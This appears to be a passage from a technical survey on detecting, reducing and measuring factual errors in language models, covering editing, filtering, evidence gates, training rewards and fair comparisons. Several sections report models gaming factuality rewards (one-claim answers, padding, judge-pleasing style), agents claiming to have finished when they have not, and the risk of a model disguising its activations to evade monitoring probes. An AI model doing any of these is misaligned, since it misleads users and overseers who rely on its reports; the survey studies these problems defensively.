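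An editor may remove too much from a draft. The RARR paper compared RARR with EFEC, an editor trained on examples, giving both the same evidence for 150 drafts that answered Natural Questions. EFEC raised the share of text that the evidence supported by 12.9 points, while RARR raised it by 8.0. But EFEC preserved the full intent of the draft in only 16.0% of cases, compared with 90.0% for RARR, and factual precision alone would not show this loss of intent.

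Chain-of-Verification (2023) has the model check its own draft. The model writes an answer, writes questions that test the answer's claims, answers those questions, and uses the results to write a final version. For the bridge, one question might be "Who designed the Ostrel Bridge?" The model answers it separately, so that the wording of the draft doesn't lead it to repeat "Marta Velling". This can catch a slip the model made while composing a long answer, but not something it learned wrongly, because the draft and the check rely on the same memory. Having the model search for the answers to its questions would solve that problem, but would require extra searches.

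Sun tested self-critique, a simpler related method. It produced a gain of 3.1 points with the original Llama judge, but the result depended on which model judged the answers. When Sun gave the same stored answers to other judges, there was a gain of 2.7 points with a large Qwen model and a loss of 3.9 points with GPT-6 Astra. Astra was also much stricter overall, passing 39.4% of the unrevised answers, compared with 61.1% for the Llama judge.

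The judges disagreed mostly about whether revisions that were longer than the first drafts were truthful. Sun allowed the revised answers twice as many tokens as the drafts, so the model had room to add claims, and a stricter judge may have found errors among them. A fair test of any revision method would keep both versions the same length, or use a ledger to count the supported and unsupported claims in each.

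### Withholding weak claims

A model that can't correct a doubtful claim can leave it out. Conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in 2024, does this with a statistical guarantee. The system splits a draft into claims, gives each one a confidence score, and removes those at or below a cutoff. The score can come from asking a model how sure it is. The guarantee comes from how the developer chooses the cutoff.

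Suppose a developer wants at least 90% of answers to contain no false claims, and has 99 earlier answers in which someone has checked every claim. For each answer, the developer records the highest confidence score of any false claim, or zero if every claim is true. Removing all claims up to that score would remove every false one. The developer sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as the cutoff for new answers, removing any claim that scores at or below it. If a new question is of the same kind as the earlier ones, the score for its answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the order, so the cutoff has at least a 90% chance of removing every false claim.

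The method works even if the confidence scores are poor. Many false claims will then have high scores, so the method will set a high cutoff and remove many true claims along with the false ones.

The guarantee applies to the average over all questions, so some kinds of question can have much higher error rates. If 80% of users ask about famous bridges and 98% of those answers are free of errors, the overall figure is still 90% when only 58% of the answers about obscure bridges are error-free. The guarantee also assumes that future questions resemble the earlier ones, so it may not hold if users start asking about tunnels. It also depends on the judgment of whoever checked the earlier answers. If they accepted a false claim because its source had copied an error, the guarantee treats that claim as true.

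An answer with no claims left counts as free of falsehoods, so a developer can always meet the target by deleting enough claims. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) measured the harm this filtering does to answers from Llama 3.3 70B, using 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems. GPT-4o supplied the confidence scores and GPT-5.4 judged the claims. Filtering met its targets on average, but once the target reached 60%, a very large share of the mathematical answers no longer led to a correct final answer. A biography is usually still useful with a sentence missing, but the rest of a proof can be useless once a doubtful step is removed.

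Emmenegger and colleagues propose choosing among whole answers instead of cutting claims out of one. Their method draws 20 answers from the model and adds the option to abstain. It multiplies the confidence scores of the claims in each answer, discards the answers whose product is below a cutoff, and picks from what remains. Ten claims with a confidence of 0.95 each give a product of only 0.60, so a long answer needs very high confidence in its claims to pass the cutoff.

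This method abstained more often than filtering, but when it did answer, it kept substantially more claims, and its mathematical answers were more often complete. When refusals were counted too, GPT-5.4 rated the filtered biographies higher, since even a shortened biography gave the reader something. The biographies this method produced were also slightly more likely to contain a falsehood than the filtered ones. Readers of proofs would probably prefer this method, though filtering may be better for readers who can use fragments.

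### The ledger as a gate

The ledgers in earlier sections measure a text that already exists. A ledger can also act as a gate that a claim or an answer has to pass before the system releases it. *ProCARE* (2026), a system that automates studies of real-world data, uses such a gate when it writes reports. Each factual claim needs a certificate that links it to a result and to the code that produced that result. A second rule limits the wording to what the type of analysis can support, so a description of who took a drug and who recovered can't become a claim that the drug caused the recovery. The system removes claims that fail or rewrites them as limitations.

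In 2026, *LEDGERMIND* applied the idea to agents that answer questions about images. The system records every tool output as a ledger entry, and the agent's later claims may cite only entries that are still active. It also checks the names and numbers in a claim against the cited entry. If a tool reads "1931" on a plaque in a photo of the Ostrel Bridge, an answer of 1913 that cites this entry fails. When the agent repairs a failed claim, it may add only what a tool result supports. In tests on several benchmarks and with several underlying models, the system improved both the accuracy of the answers and the faithfulness of the steps behind them.

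*Omni-Decision* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a similar design that works with video, sound, images and web pages. The agent first lists the facts it needs to answer the question. A separate critic reads each tool result and decides whether it meets one of those needs, and fixed rules then update the ledger. The agent counts as ready to answer only when no essential need is open, every required value is filled in, and no two sources conflict. If it can't meet these conditions, it reports that the evidence is insufficient. After repeated failed attempts to finish, it may still give its best answer, but the system marks that answer as forced.

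The agent answered 81.4% of 360 questions correctly, seven questions more than Gemini 3.1 Pro working directly (79.4%), at about 43% of the cost per question. A minimal agent with the same underlying models but no such structure scored 5.6%. That comparison shows the value of the whole design, including the planning and the separate critic, so it doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

The clearest test of a gate on its own involves a gate that controls when an agent may stop working. Agents often report that they have finished when they haven't. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) introduced evidence-carrying termination, which allows an agent to stop with an answer only if a program can rebuild that answer from the log.

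The gate needs three documents. A contract, which the agent can't write or change, lists the values the answer must contain, the people or things and dates they must cover, and the calculations the agent may use. A log holds a receipt for every tool call that records the call's result and whether it succeeded. The agent then submits a certificate that lists each value with the receipts and calculation behind it.

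Suppose the task is to find the average number of lorries that crossed the Ostrel Bridge each day in March, and the agent's answer is 1,240. The program checks that:

1. the certificate belongs to this task and this log;
2. it contains every value that the contract requires and no forbidden extras;
3. the receipts exist and come from successful tool calls;
4. they cover the Ostrel Bridge and the whole of March;
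5. the contract allows an average, and averaging the logged counts again gives 1,240.

If any check fails, the agent receives the reason and has to continue. The decision does not involve a language model, so the same documents always produce the same result.

In the first test, Liu made eight faulty versions of each of 36 invented tasks, with faults such as evidence about the wrong subject, a missing value or a reference to a receipt that didn't exist. The gate let through none of the 288 faulty versions, while the fixed rules at the core of an existing critic let through 252. A language model that read the whole log let through 56 and also rejected 18 of the 36 sound versions.

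The perfect score is less impressive because Liu designed the faults to break the same requirements that the program checks, which Liu says favours the gate. The test is more useful for showing which checks matter. Without the check for missing values, all 36 answers with a missing value passed, and without the recalculation, all 36 answers with an altered value passed. Removing the check on whether a tool call had succeeded made no difference, because other checks caught the same cases.

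In the second test, agents worked on 22 new tasks, starting either from a log with all the evidence or from one with some of it missing. They could make further tool calls before stopping.

| Check before stopping | Stopped without support, of 66 incomplete starts | Finished with a supported answer, of 132 runs | Kept going needlessly, of 66 complete starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing critic | 47 | 84 | 0 |
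| The same critic with a recovery step | 40 | 92 | 0 |
| Language model that reads the full log | 18 | 64 | 21 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 97 | 0 |

The zero in the first column again follows largely from the design. The second column is more informative, because a gate that never let the agent finish would also prevent unsupported answers. This gate produced at least as many supported answers as the best alternative. Each run took about 0.9 more turns and 4,650 more tokens than the critic with a recovery step, and cost about a quarter of a cent more. Liu tested one model on artificial tasks with exact answers, so the results are weak evidence about questions such as why the county rebuilt the bridge, where no calculation can reproduce the answer.

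A gate certifies only that an answer agrees with the record, which may itself be wrong. If the logged lorry counts include buses, the recalculation will still give 1,240, and the agent will stop with a wrong answer that the gate has certified. The software that writes the receipts could also record a result incorrectly, or two valid receipts could disagree, and the program cannot determine which one is correct.

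An answer can agree with accurate sources and still fail the user. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) describes answers to medical questions that present evidence about one drug as if it concerned another. Every claim comes from a real document, so the usual hallucination and citation checks do not detect the error. Liu's gate would reject such an answer if the contract named the drug and the receipt correctly recorded which drug the document was about. If the contract specified only "the recovery rate in the trial", the wrong drug's figure would pass.

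## Interventions made in training

Searches, revisions and gates add work to every answer, whereas training changes the model's parameters once, and later answers need no extra checks. A ledger can supply the training signal. The model writes answers, a judge scores their claims, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

### From claim scores to preferences

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, did this without human labels, which are slow to collect. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters wrote ten short biographies of each person in the training set, and a judge scored each one by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, and in each pair the biography with the higher score became the preferred answer. An algorithm called direct preference optimization (DPO) then adjusted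 the model to reduce

loss = −log σ(β [log *p*(*a*)/*p*₀(*a*) − log *p*(*b*)/*p*₀(*b*)]).

Here *a* is the preferred answer and *b* is the rejected one. An answer's probability is *p* under the model in training and *p*₀ under the starting model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the starting model. The loss falls as *a* becomes more likely and *b* less likely.

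Tian and colleagues also tried a score that doesn't need Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and the model being trained answered it 20 times. If 17 of the answers were "cello", the claim scored 85%. This method relies on correct answers being more consistent than wrong ones, but a model can be consistently wrong. The score is also the share of the most common answer, even if the original claim gave a different one.

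Training on the Wikipedia score gave an error rate 58% lower on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions than that of Llama-2-chat, a model trained on ordinary human preferences. The tests covered only 59 people and 50 medical conditions. Training on the Wikipedia score was also the only method that increased the number of correct statements and reduced the number of wrong ones on both tasks. The other methods, which included DoLa and inference-time intervention, improved one count but made the other worse.

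These gains may not extend to other kinds of questions. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) reports that after training on biographies, nearly every preference method improved the biographies a Llama 3 model wrote, but nearly all did poorly on other tests, such as questions with false premises.

Training a model on text more accurate than its own can make it less accurate. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write biographies with and without retrieved passages. With the passages, 55.4% of its claims were supported, compared with 39.1% from memory. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the retrieval-based biographies to those it wrote from memory. After this training, only 23.5% of its claims from memory were supported, and errors per biography rose from 22.0 to 34.9. When the preferred and rejected biographies were both written from memory,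 the share of supported claims rose from 39.1% to 41.6%.

Lin and colleagues attribute this result to facts in the better biographies that the model didn't know. If a training text names Jonas Petrie as the designer of the Ostrel Bridge and the model has never learned that name, the model learns to state names it can't recall. FLAME therefore trains the model on its own answers to questions that call for facts, and scores factuality separately from helpfulness. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this raised precision on biographies by 5.6 points over standard training. For general requests, a judge preferred its answers 51.2% of the time, so they were about as helpful as before.

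### Reinforcement learning and the one-claim answer

DPO usually learns from answers collected beforehand. In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers as it trains, so the scores reflect its current mistakes. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question and each answer *i* receives a reward *rᵢ*. The algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage,

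*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Most of these methods also use a KL penalty, which grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of the starting model.

Suppose the reward is precision alone, and the model writes four answers about the Ostrel Bridge. One makes a single safe claim and scores 1.00. Two have 19 supported claims and one unsupported claim each, so they score 0.95. The last has 18 supported claims and two unsupported ones, so it scores 0.90. The group's mean is 0.95, so training makes the one-claim answer more likely but does not reinforce the answers with 19 supported claims. After many rounds, the model could learn to make only one trivial claim, such as that the Ostrel Bridge is a bridge.

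### Paying for detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a Meta paper first released in 2025, designed a reward to prevent this. For an answer with *T* claims, of which the judge finds *F* supported, the reward is

*R* = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*W*,

or −1 if the answer ignores the required format. The middle term pays for detail. *W* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one that the untrained model wrote, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

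The paper adds 1 to *T* to avoid dividing by zero, which also penalises very short answers. A single correct claim now scores 1/2. A model still gains slightly by writing half as much to avoid one mistake, because ten correct claims out of ten score 10/11, or 0.91, while 19 out of 20 score 19/21, or 0.90.

The relevance term addresses a different exploit, in which the model pads its answer with accurate but irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by stating that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and precise but told the reader little about Wildes.

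Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 7,000 questions written by a larger Llama model. They used 3,000 to train the model to imitate its own most accurate answers and the other 4,000 for reinforcement learning. They got *F* and *T* from VeriScore, which normally takes about two minutes per answer, and rewrote it to run its steps in parallel, cutting the time to under five seconds.

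The tests used six sets of questions: LongFact, FAVA, AlpacaFact, Biography and the hardest parts of Factory and FactBench. The table gives averages over all six. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answer over the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
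| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The precision reward didn't produce one-claim answers here, perhaps partly because of the added 1. Instead, the model added correct but less relevant facts, and its win rate fell. Adding the detail term made this worse, even though precision and the number of supported claims both rose. That model would have ranked first on a ledger alone, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 36.9% of the time.

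The paper presents a reward with three parts, but its main model was trained with λ = 0, which removes the detail term. The last row suggests that a large λ is risky because the model can make up for an irrelevant answer by making it longer. At λ = 0.1, going from 15 supported claims to 43 adds as much reward as winning the relevance comparison.

DPO reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as the main model, but its win rate was only 37.8%. The main model still made many errors on hard subjects. On biographies, its precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, so more than half of its claims remained unsupported.

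### An all-or-nothing reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a much simpler reward. An answer earns 1 if a judge model, Qwen3-32B, finds no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. The judge reads the whole answer at once instead of splitting it into claims, which makes training two to four times faster than with VeriScore as the reward. An answer of "I don't know" also earns 1.

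This reward encourages shorter answers even more strongly than precision does. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong and the judge catches every error. An answer with 20 claims would earn the reward only 36% of the time, compared with 77% for five claims and 95% for one. Abstaining would earn it every time. Only the KL penalty counters this incentive, by penalizing the model for departing from its usual way of answering. In one experiment with a weak penalty of 0.001, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers. Raising the penalty to 0.003 prevented this.

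The table compares this reward with a VeriScore reward on Qwen3-8B. The error rate for long answers is the share of claims without support, averaged over biographies and a second set of questions. For short questions, it is the share of questions the model answered wrongly when it could abstain.

| Training | Error rate, long answers | Error rate, short questions | Average of ten ability tests | AlpacaEval |
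| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 61.6 | 54.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 59.6 | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 62.2 | 53.9 |

The ability tests cover instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding. The VeriScore reward lowered scores the most on AlpacaEval, in which a model judges the general quality of answers. The binary reward seems to preserve other abilities, but the tests also influenced this result, because the researchers stopped training if the score on any test fell by more than 10%.

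Training cut the model's biographies from 30.0 claims to 13.6. The number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model mostly dropped false ones. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model abstained 55.2% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% of all questions to 26.8%, while correct ones fell from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers told the model to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not forgotten the answers.

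A reward based on contradictions doesn't penalise claims that the retrieved pages neither support nor contradict. If no retrieved page mentions who designed the Ostrel Bridge, for example, the model can name anyone without losing its reward. Training could therefore, in theory, push the model towards claims that nobody can check. The long-answer results are somewhat reassuring, because the final test required support for each claim.

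### Rewarding facts the model already knows

The binary reward relies on the KL penalty to keep answers informative. Li and colleagues instead pay the model for including particular facts. Their checklist of facts from the model's own earlier answers supplies two parts of the reward: recall and checklist precision. Checklist precision is the number of items an answer states correctly divided by the number it either states correctly or contradicts. A small truthfulness model then scores every claim in the answer, including those outside the checklist. The full reward is

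*R* = κ × recall + γ × checklist precision + μ × truthfulness + smaller terms for style, format and length.

Neither the checklist nor the truthfulness model needs a search during training. After about 20 hours of preparation, scoring an answer took 2.0 seconds, compared with 10.6 seconds with FActScore.

Li and colleagues varied the weights on Qwen2.5-14B. LongWiki is a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles. Its recall here is the capped count used in F1@K, with *K* = 32. The win rate is against the untrained model on Factory's questions.

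| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% | 81.5% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% | 15.3% |
| Both (κ = γ = 1/4, μ = 1/2) | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% | 65.5% |

The truthfulness reward produced the most accurate answers but by far the least useful ones. Answers trained with the combined reward were less accurate, but recall stayed slightly above its starting level. FActScore also rose by about 18 points on the 7-billion-parameter version and 19 on the 32-billion-parameter version.

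Those gains are relative to a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions and instead answers by imitating ten examples. The method raised the FActScore of the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-14B only from 61.1% to 65.0%. It had a larger effect on how much information the model's answers included. On LongFact, recall rose from 41.2% to 68.6%, while precision rose from 78.8% to 80.8%. The main results cover only factual questions, so they don't show how the method affected other skills, such as coding.

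This approach avoids FLAME's problem of teaching a model to state unfamiliar facts, but it can't teach the model anything new. Because the truthfulness model is trained on Wikipedia checks, it should discourage some of the language model's false claims, but it may miss others and reward the language model for repeating them.

### Labelling the reasoning before answering

*Only Say What You Know* describes a method that trains on examples instead of a reward. A reasoning model writes out its thoughts before it answers, and the method, called calibration-aware generation, teaches it to mark which of those thoughts to trust. To build the examples:

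1. The model reasons about a question and answers it.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the reasoning. A step is "reliable" if the supported share of its claims reaches a threshold, and "unreliable" otherwise.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer, removing or softening whatever depends on an unreliable step and adding nothing new.
4. The model learns to produce the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer.

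After training, the model writes the labels itself, without a search. Smaller models can go through an extra stage, distillation, in which they write their own answers and learn from the probabilities that a larger trained model assigns to words.

The threshold follows the same logic as Kalai and colleagues' penalty for wrong answers. If a correct statement gains *u*₁ points and a wrong one loses *u*₂, the model should make the statement when its chance of being right is at least *u*₂/(*u*₁ + *u*₂). Thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5 worked best. At 0.4, a wrong statement loses two thirds of what a correct one gains, which is lenient for medical or legal use.

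On five sets of questions, Qwen3-8B's precision rose from 60.2% to 70.8%, while its recall fell from 79.4% to 73.1%. Its F1 score, which combines the two, rose from 65.6 to 69.1, and to 70.6 with distillation. For Llama 3.1 8B, both precision and recall rose. The three Qwen3 models' answers were 56% to 63% shorter, but their reasoning was only 3% to 13% shorter. The trained models also did better on short factual questions and on a test of general chat.

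Changing "unreliable" labels to "reliable" made the answers longer, and the reverse change made them shorter, so the labels do influence the answers. But VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the final scores, and GPT-5 both rewrote the training answers and judged the results, so training may partly have taught the model to produce answers that these two tools score highly.

The same experiments show that search can help much more than training. On biographies, calibration-aware training raised Qwen3-8B's F1 score from 39.9 to 49.7. Giving the original model retrieved passages raised it to 84.4, and combining the two gave 86.5. This kind of training seems most useful when the model has to answer from memory.

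### A checklist for each question

Li and colleagues' checklist contains only what the model has already learned. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a rubric of what a good answer to each question should cover. GPT-5.4 and a Gemini 3 model each list required and optional points, based on a reference document if there is one, and a third model merges the lists. An answer that covers every required point gets a coverage score, *C*, of at least 0.8, and one that covers only some gets a proportional share of the 0.8. Optional points can add up to 0.2, but only if the answer covers every required point.

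Their strictest reward, *G*, is 1 if every factual sentence in the answer is supported and 0 otherwise. Unlike the binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues, it penalises missing evidence as well as contradictions. In early runs with a DeepSeek model, answers shrank sharply within a few training steps, so Wang and colleagues added a penalty for very short ones. Their combined reward is

*R* = 0.5*G* + 0.4*C* + 0.1*W*,

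where *W* again marks a win against the untrained model's answer.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. The first three measures are averages over four tests of factual answers. The last two are CL-bench, which is a set of tasks scored with checklists, and a comparison of the model's creative writing with another model's. Wang and colleagues did not train for either of these two.

| Reward | Answers with full support | Coverage | Claims per answer | CL-bench | Creative writing, win rate |
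| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| Support, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 13.1% | 20.6% |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 15.9% | 37.6% |
| Combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 13.6% | 29.2% |

The support-only reward nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers but halved the win rate in creative writing, where support hardly matters. The coverage-only reward had the opposite effect. The combined reward improved all five measures, by only one point on CL-bench and moderately on the other four. On the DeepSeek model, it raised full support from 20.6% to 38.2% and coverage from 36.4% to 46.1%.

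The weights explain why the combined reward doesn't lead to one-sentence answers. Suppose a full answer covers every required point, wins the comparison and has no optional points. Its reward is 0.92 if all its sentences are supported and 0.42 if one is not. A safe sentence that covers one required point in ten and loses the comparison gets 0.53. So the full answer has the higher expected reward if the chance that all its sentences are supported is above about 22%. If support were the only reward, the full answer would have to be as likely to be fully supported as the safe sentence to match its expected reward.

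None of these rewards gave the model knowledge it lacked. When Qwen3-4B wrote biographies from memory, about 10% were fully supported before training and fewer than 1% after it, whichever reward the researchers used.

### Rewards from the model's internal activations

A probe, the small classifier used in inference-time intervention, evaluates the model's activations and takes far less compute to run than the judges described so far, which evaluate its text. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to reward Gemma 3 12B for correcting its own mistakes.

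One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates the chance that each one is false. When that chance is high, the model starts a separate exchange in which it can keep, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and the reward combines these scores with checks that the text is clear and on topic. The probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used web search to check the claims. Running the probes for 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini directly would have cost about $344,000.

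The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model writing more accurate first drafts. Another 13 came from its retractions and corrections, for which it wrote 32 versions and used the one the probes rated best. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections into the text as the model wrote, which made it more careful in the rest of the answer. A developer who used the trained model without the probes would therefore get a reduction of about 10%. The probes flagged only 56% of the false claims, and the model mishandled 42% of those.

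The drafts averaged 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so they were not more accurate merely because they made fewer claims. Scores on standard tests hardly changed, apart from a drop of two points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also explores using internal signals as a reward, in systems where several agents work with retrieved documents.

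When a probe supplies the reward, training changes the activations the probe reads. A model could learn to disguise its activations instead of improving its answers, which would also make the probe useless for monitoring the model later. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read text from the model being trained, so the trained model could influence the score only through what it wrote. They found no sign that it had learned to evade the probes, but acknowledge that it might with longer training.

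### Training to satisfy the judge

A false claim that the judge accepts earns as much reward as a true one, whatever the judge reads. If a judge catches wrong names but misses most wrong dates, training will remove the wrong names and leave most of the wrong dates, and scores from the same judge will then overstate the model's improvement.

Chen, Asai and colleagues compared rewards and found that several had unintended effects. A judge of general quality gave so much weight to detail that correcting a factual error raised one answer's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Training on that judge's scores increased the share of unsupported claims in long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%. A reward based on the share of claims that were not contradicted led the model to add correct but less relevant statements. When the judge rated factuality from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in the style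 that the judge scored highly.

Researchers checked for such tricks in several ways. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models as judges in training and in the final test, although both sets of judges followed VeriScore's procedure and could miss the same problems. Li and colleagues trained without searches and then tested with methods that search. Prasad and colleagues had Gemini compare 1,000 pairs of answers with the models' names hidden, and it chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. This suggests the training had not made the answers worse in some way that the claim counts missed. Prasad and colleagues also audited examples by hand, because the same Gemini-based procedure had labelled the training data and scored the results. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did no human checks, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer.

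The strongest reason for caution comes from another team's attempt to use two of these rewards. *Only Say What You Know* retrained models with the binary reward and with the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, as baselines for its own method.

| Reward, model and questions | Precision in the original paper | Precision in the re-test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binary reward, Qwen3-8B, biographies | 23.8% to 54.2% | 30.7% to 29.6% |
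| *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Llama 3.1 8B, average | 45.0% to 68.1% | 62.9% to 63.0% |

In the re-test, the Llama model stated more supported facts, with recall rising from 67.7% to 80.6%, but its precision did not improve. The comparison with the original results isn't exact, because the re-test used different training questions and a different judge, its Llama average covers five of the original six sets of questions, and researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own. Still, a gain of 23 or 30 points disappeared when another team did the training and judging, so there is little reason to expect the same gain elsewhere. Both original teams released their code, so someone could narrow down the cause by training the models as the papers describe and scoring them with the re-test's judge.

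## Comparing a model with and without an intervention

A gain that disappears when another team repeats the work may have come from how the first team ran the comparison. Small differences in the questions, tools or judging can easily produce a gain of several points.

### The same questions, tools and ledger

In April 2026, a viral post claimed that Anthropic had secretly made its model Claude Opus 4.6 worse. The evidence was a retest on BridgeBench, a benchmark that includes a hallucination test. The model's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized* reports that a critic found the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the scores barely changed. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’* (Okoth, 2026) reports that the remaining difference was within the normal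 variation between runs.

The software around the model also has to stay the same. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, many reports compared its score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, with 7.8% for its predecessor. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Astra used software that preserved its reasoning between requests, while the older model used the benchmark's standard software. With the standard software, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still an improvement of about 55 points, but the other 37 points of the reported gain came from the software. A factuality test would have the same fault if the new version could search the web and the old one could not.

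The developer should also choose the splitter, the search and the judge before testing either version, and use the same ones for both. Losing one "because" raised the bridge answer's precision from 25% to 60%, so a change of splitter could be mistaken for an improvement in the model. Even the same splitter may treat the versions differently. For example, if the intervention makes the model write in bullet points, the splitter might find more claims in the same content. If the number of claims per 100 words differs sharply between the versions, a person should split some answers from each by hand.

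The judge shouldn't know which version wrote a claim. If the judge reads whole answers, their length or style can reveal the version even when the model's name is hidden. It is safer to shuffle the claims from both versions and show the judge one claim at a time with its packet. If both answers contain the claim that the Ostrel Bridge opened in 1931, the judge can check it once and the verdict can go into both ledgers.

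The comparison should also use a judge that did not supply a training reward or remove claims from drafts, because a reused judge would miss the same errors again.

A comparison needs to report precision alongside the number of claims and the rate of abstention. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a short-answer test in which a small version of GPT-5 answered 22% of the questions correctly, compared with 24% for its predecessor. The new model looks slightly worse on accuracy alone, but wrong answers fell from 75% to 26% because it declined to answer about half of the questions, while the old model declined almost none.

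Adjusting for answer length can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores on HealthBench, a health benchmark on which longer answers have more chances to earn points. GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 with answers averaging 2,313 characters, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6 with answers averaging 1,764. OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds 2.99 for every 500 below. The adjusted scores are 56.5 for GPT-5.5 and 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

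### Intervals for claims that share an answer

Because errors cluster within answers, 20 claims from one biography say less about a model than one claim from each of 20 biographies. If every answer has *m* claims and the correlation between verdicts in the same answer is ρ, then the variance of the supported share is

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

times what it would be for independent claims. Suppose 100 answers contain 20 claims each, and 80% of the claims are supported. Treating all 2,000 claims as independent gives a 95% interval of 1.8 points on either side. With a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 6.7 times as large and the interval is 4.5 points on either side. The 2,000 claims then carry about as much information as 300 independent ones.

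A developer can get a suitable interval without estimating ρ by using the bootstrap. A program draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats. For each question drawn, it takes both versions' answers with all their claims, then calculates the difference in precision. The program repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

Comparing the two versions' scores question by question also makes the comparison more sensitive, because a hard question lowers both scores. Suppose each version's precision varies between questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.7. With 100 shared questions, the interval for the difference extends 3.8 points on either side. With 100 different questions for each version, it extends 6.9 points. A five-point gain would therefore be clear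 with shared questions but could easily be chance with different ones.

### How judge errors distort the result

A larger test narrows the interval but doesn't remove the judge's errors. Let *p* be the true share of supported claims, *a* the share of those claims that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of all other claims that it accepts. The share that the judge reports as supported is then

*q* = *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*).

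The agent that Chen and colleagues tested on fact-checking datasets had *a* = 67.2% and *b* = 11.5%. The table uses those rates for a model before any intervention, after a real improvement, and after a change only to the wording of its claims.

| Situation | Truly supported | Supported claims the judge accepts | Reported as supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 80% | 67.2% | 56.1% |
| More accurate claims | 90% | 67.2% | 61.6% |
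| New wording only | 80% | 77.2% | 64.1% |

The real improvement of 10 points appears as 5.6 points, while the new wording appears as a gain of 8 points even though the model is no more accurate. A developer choosing between the two interventions would pick the useless one. Such a shift is plausible because many interventions change how a model writes. Some bring its wording closer to that of its sources, which makes a match easier to see, and others add caution.

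If the error rates are known, rearranging the equation recovers the true share:

*p* = (*q* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

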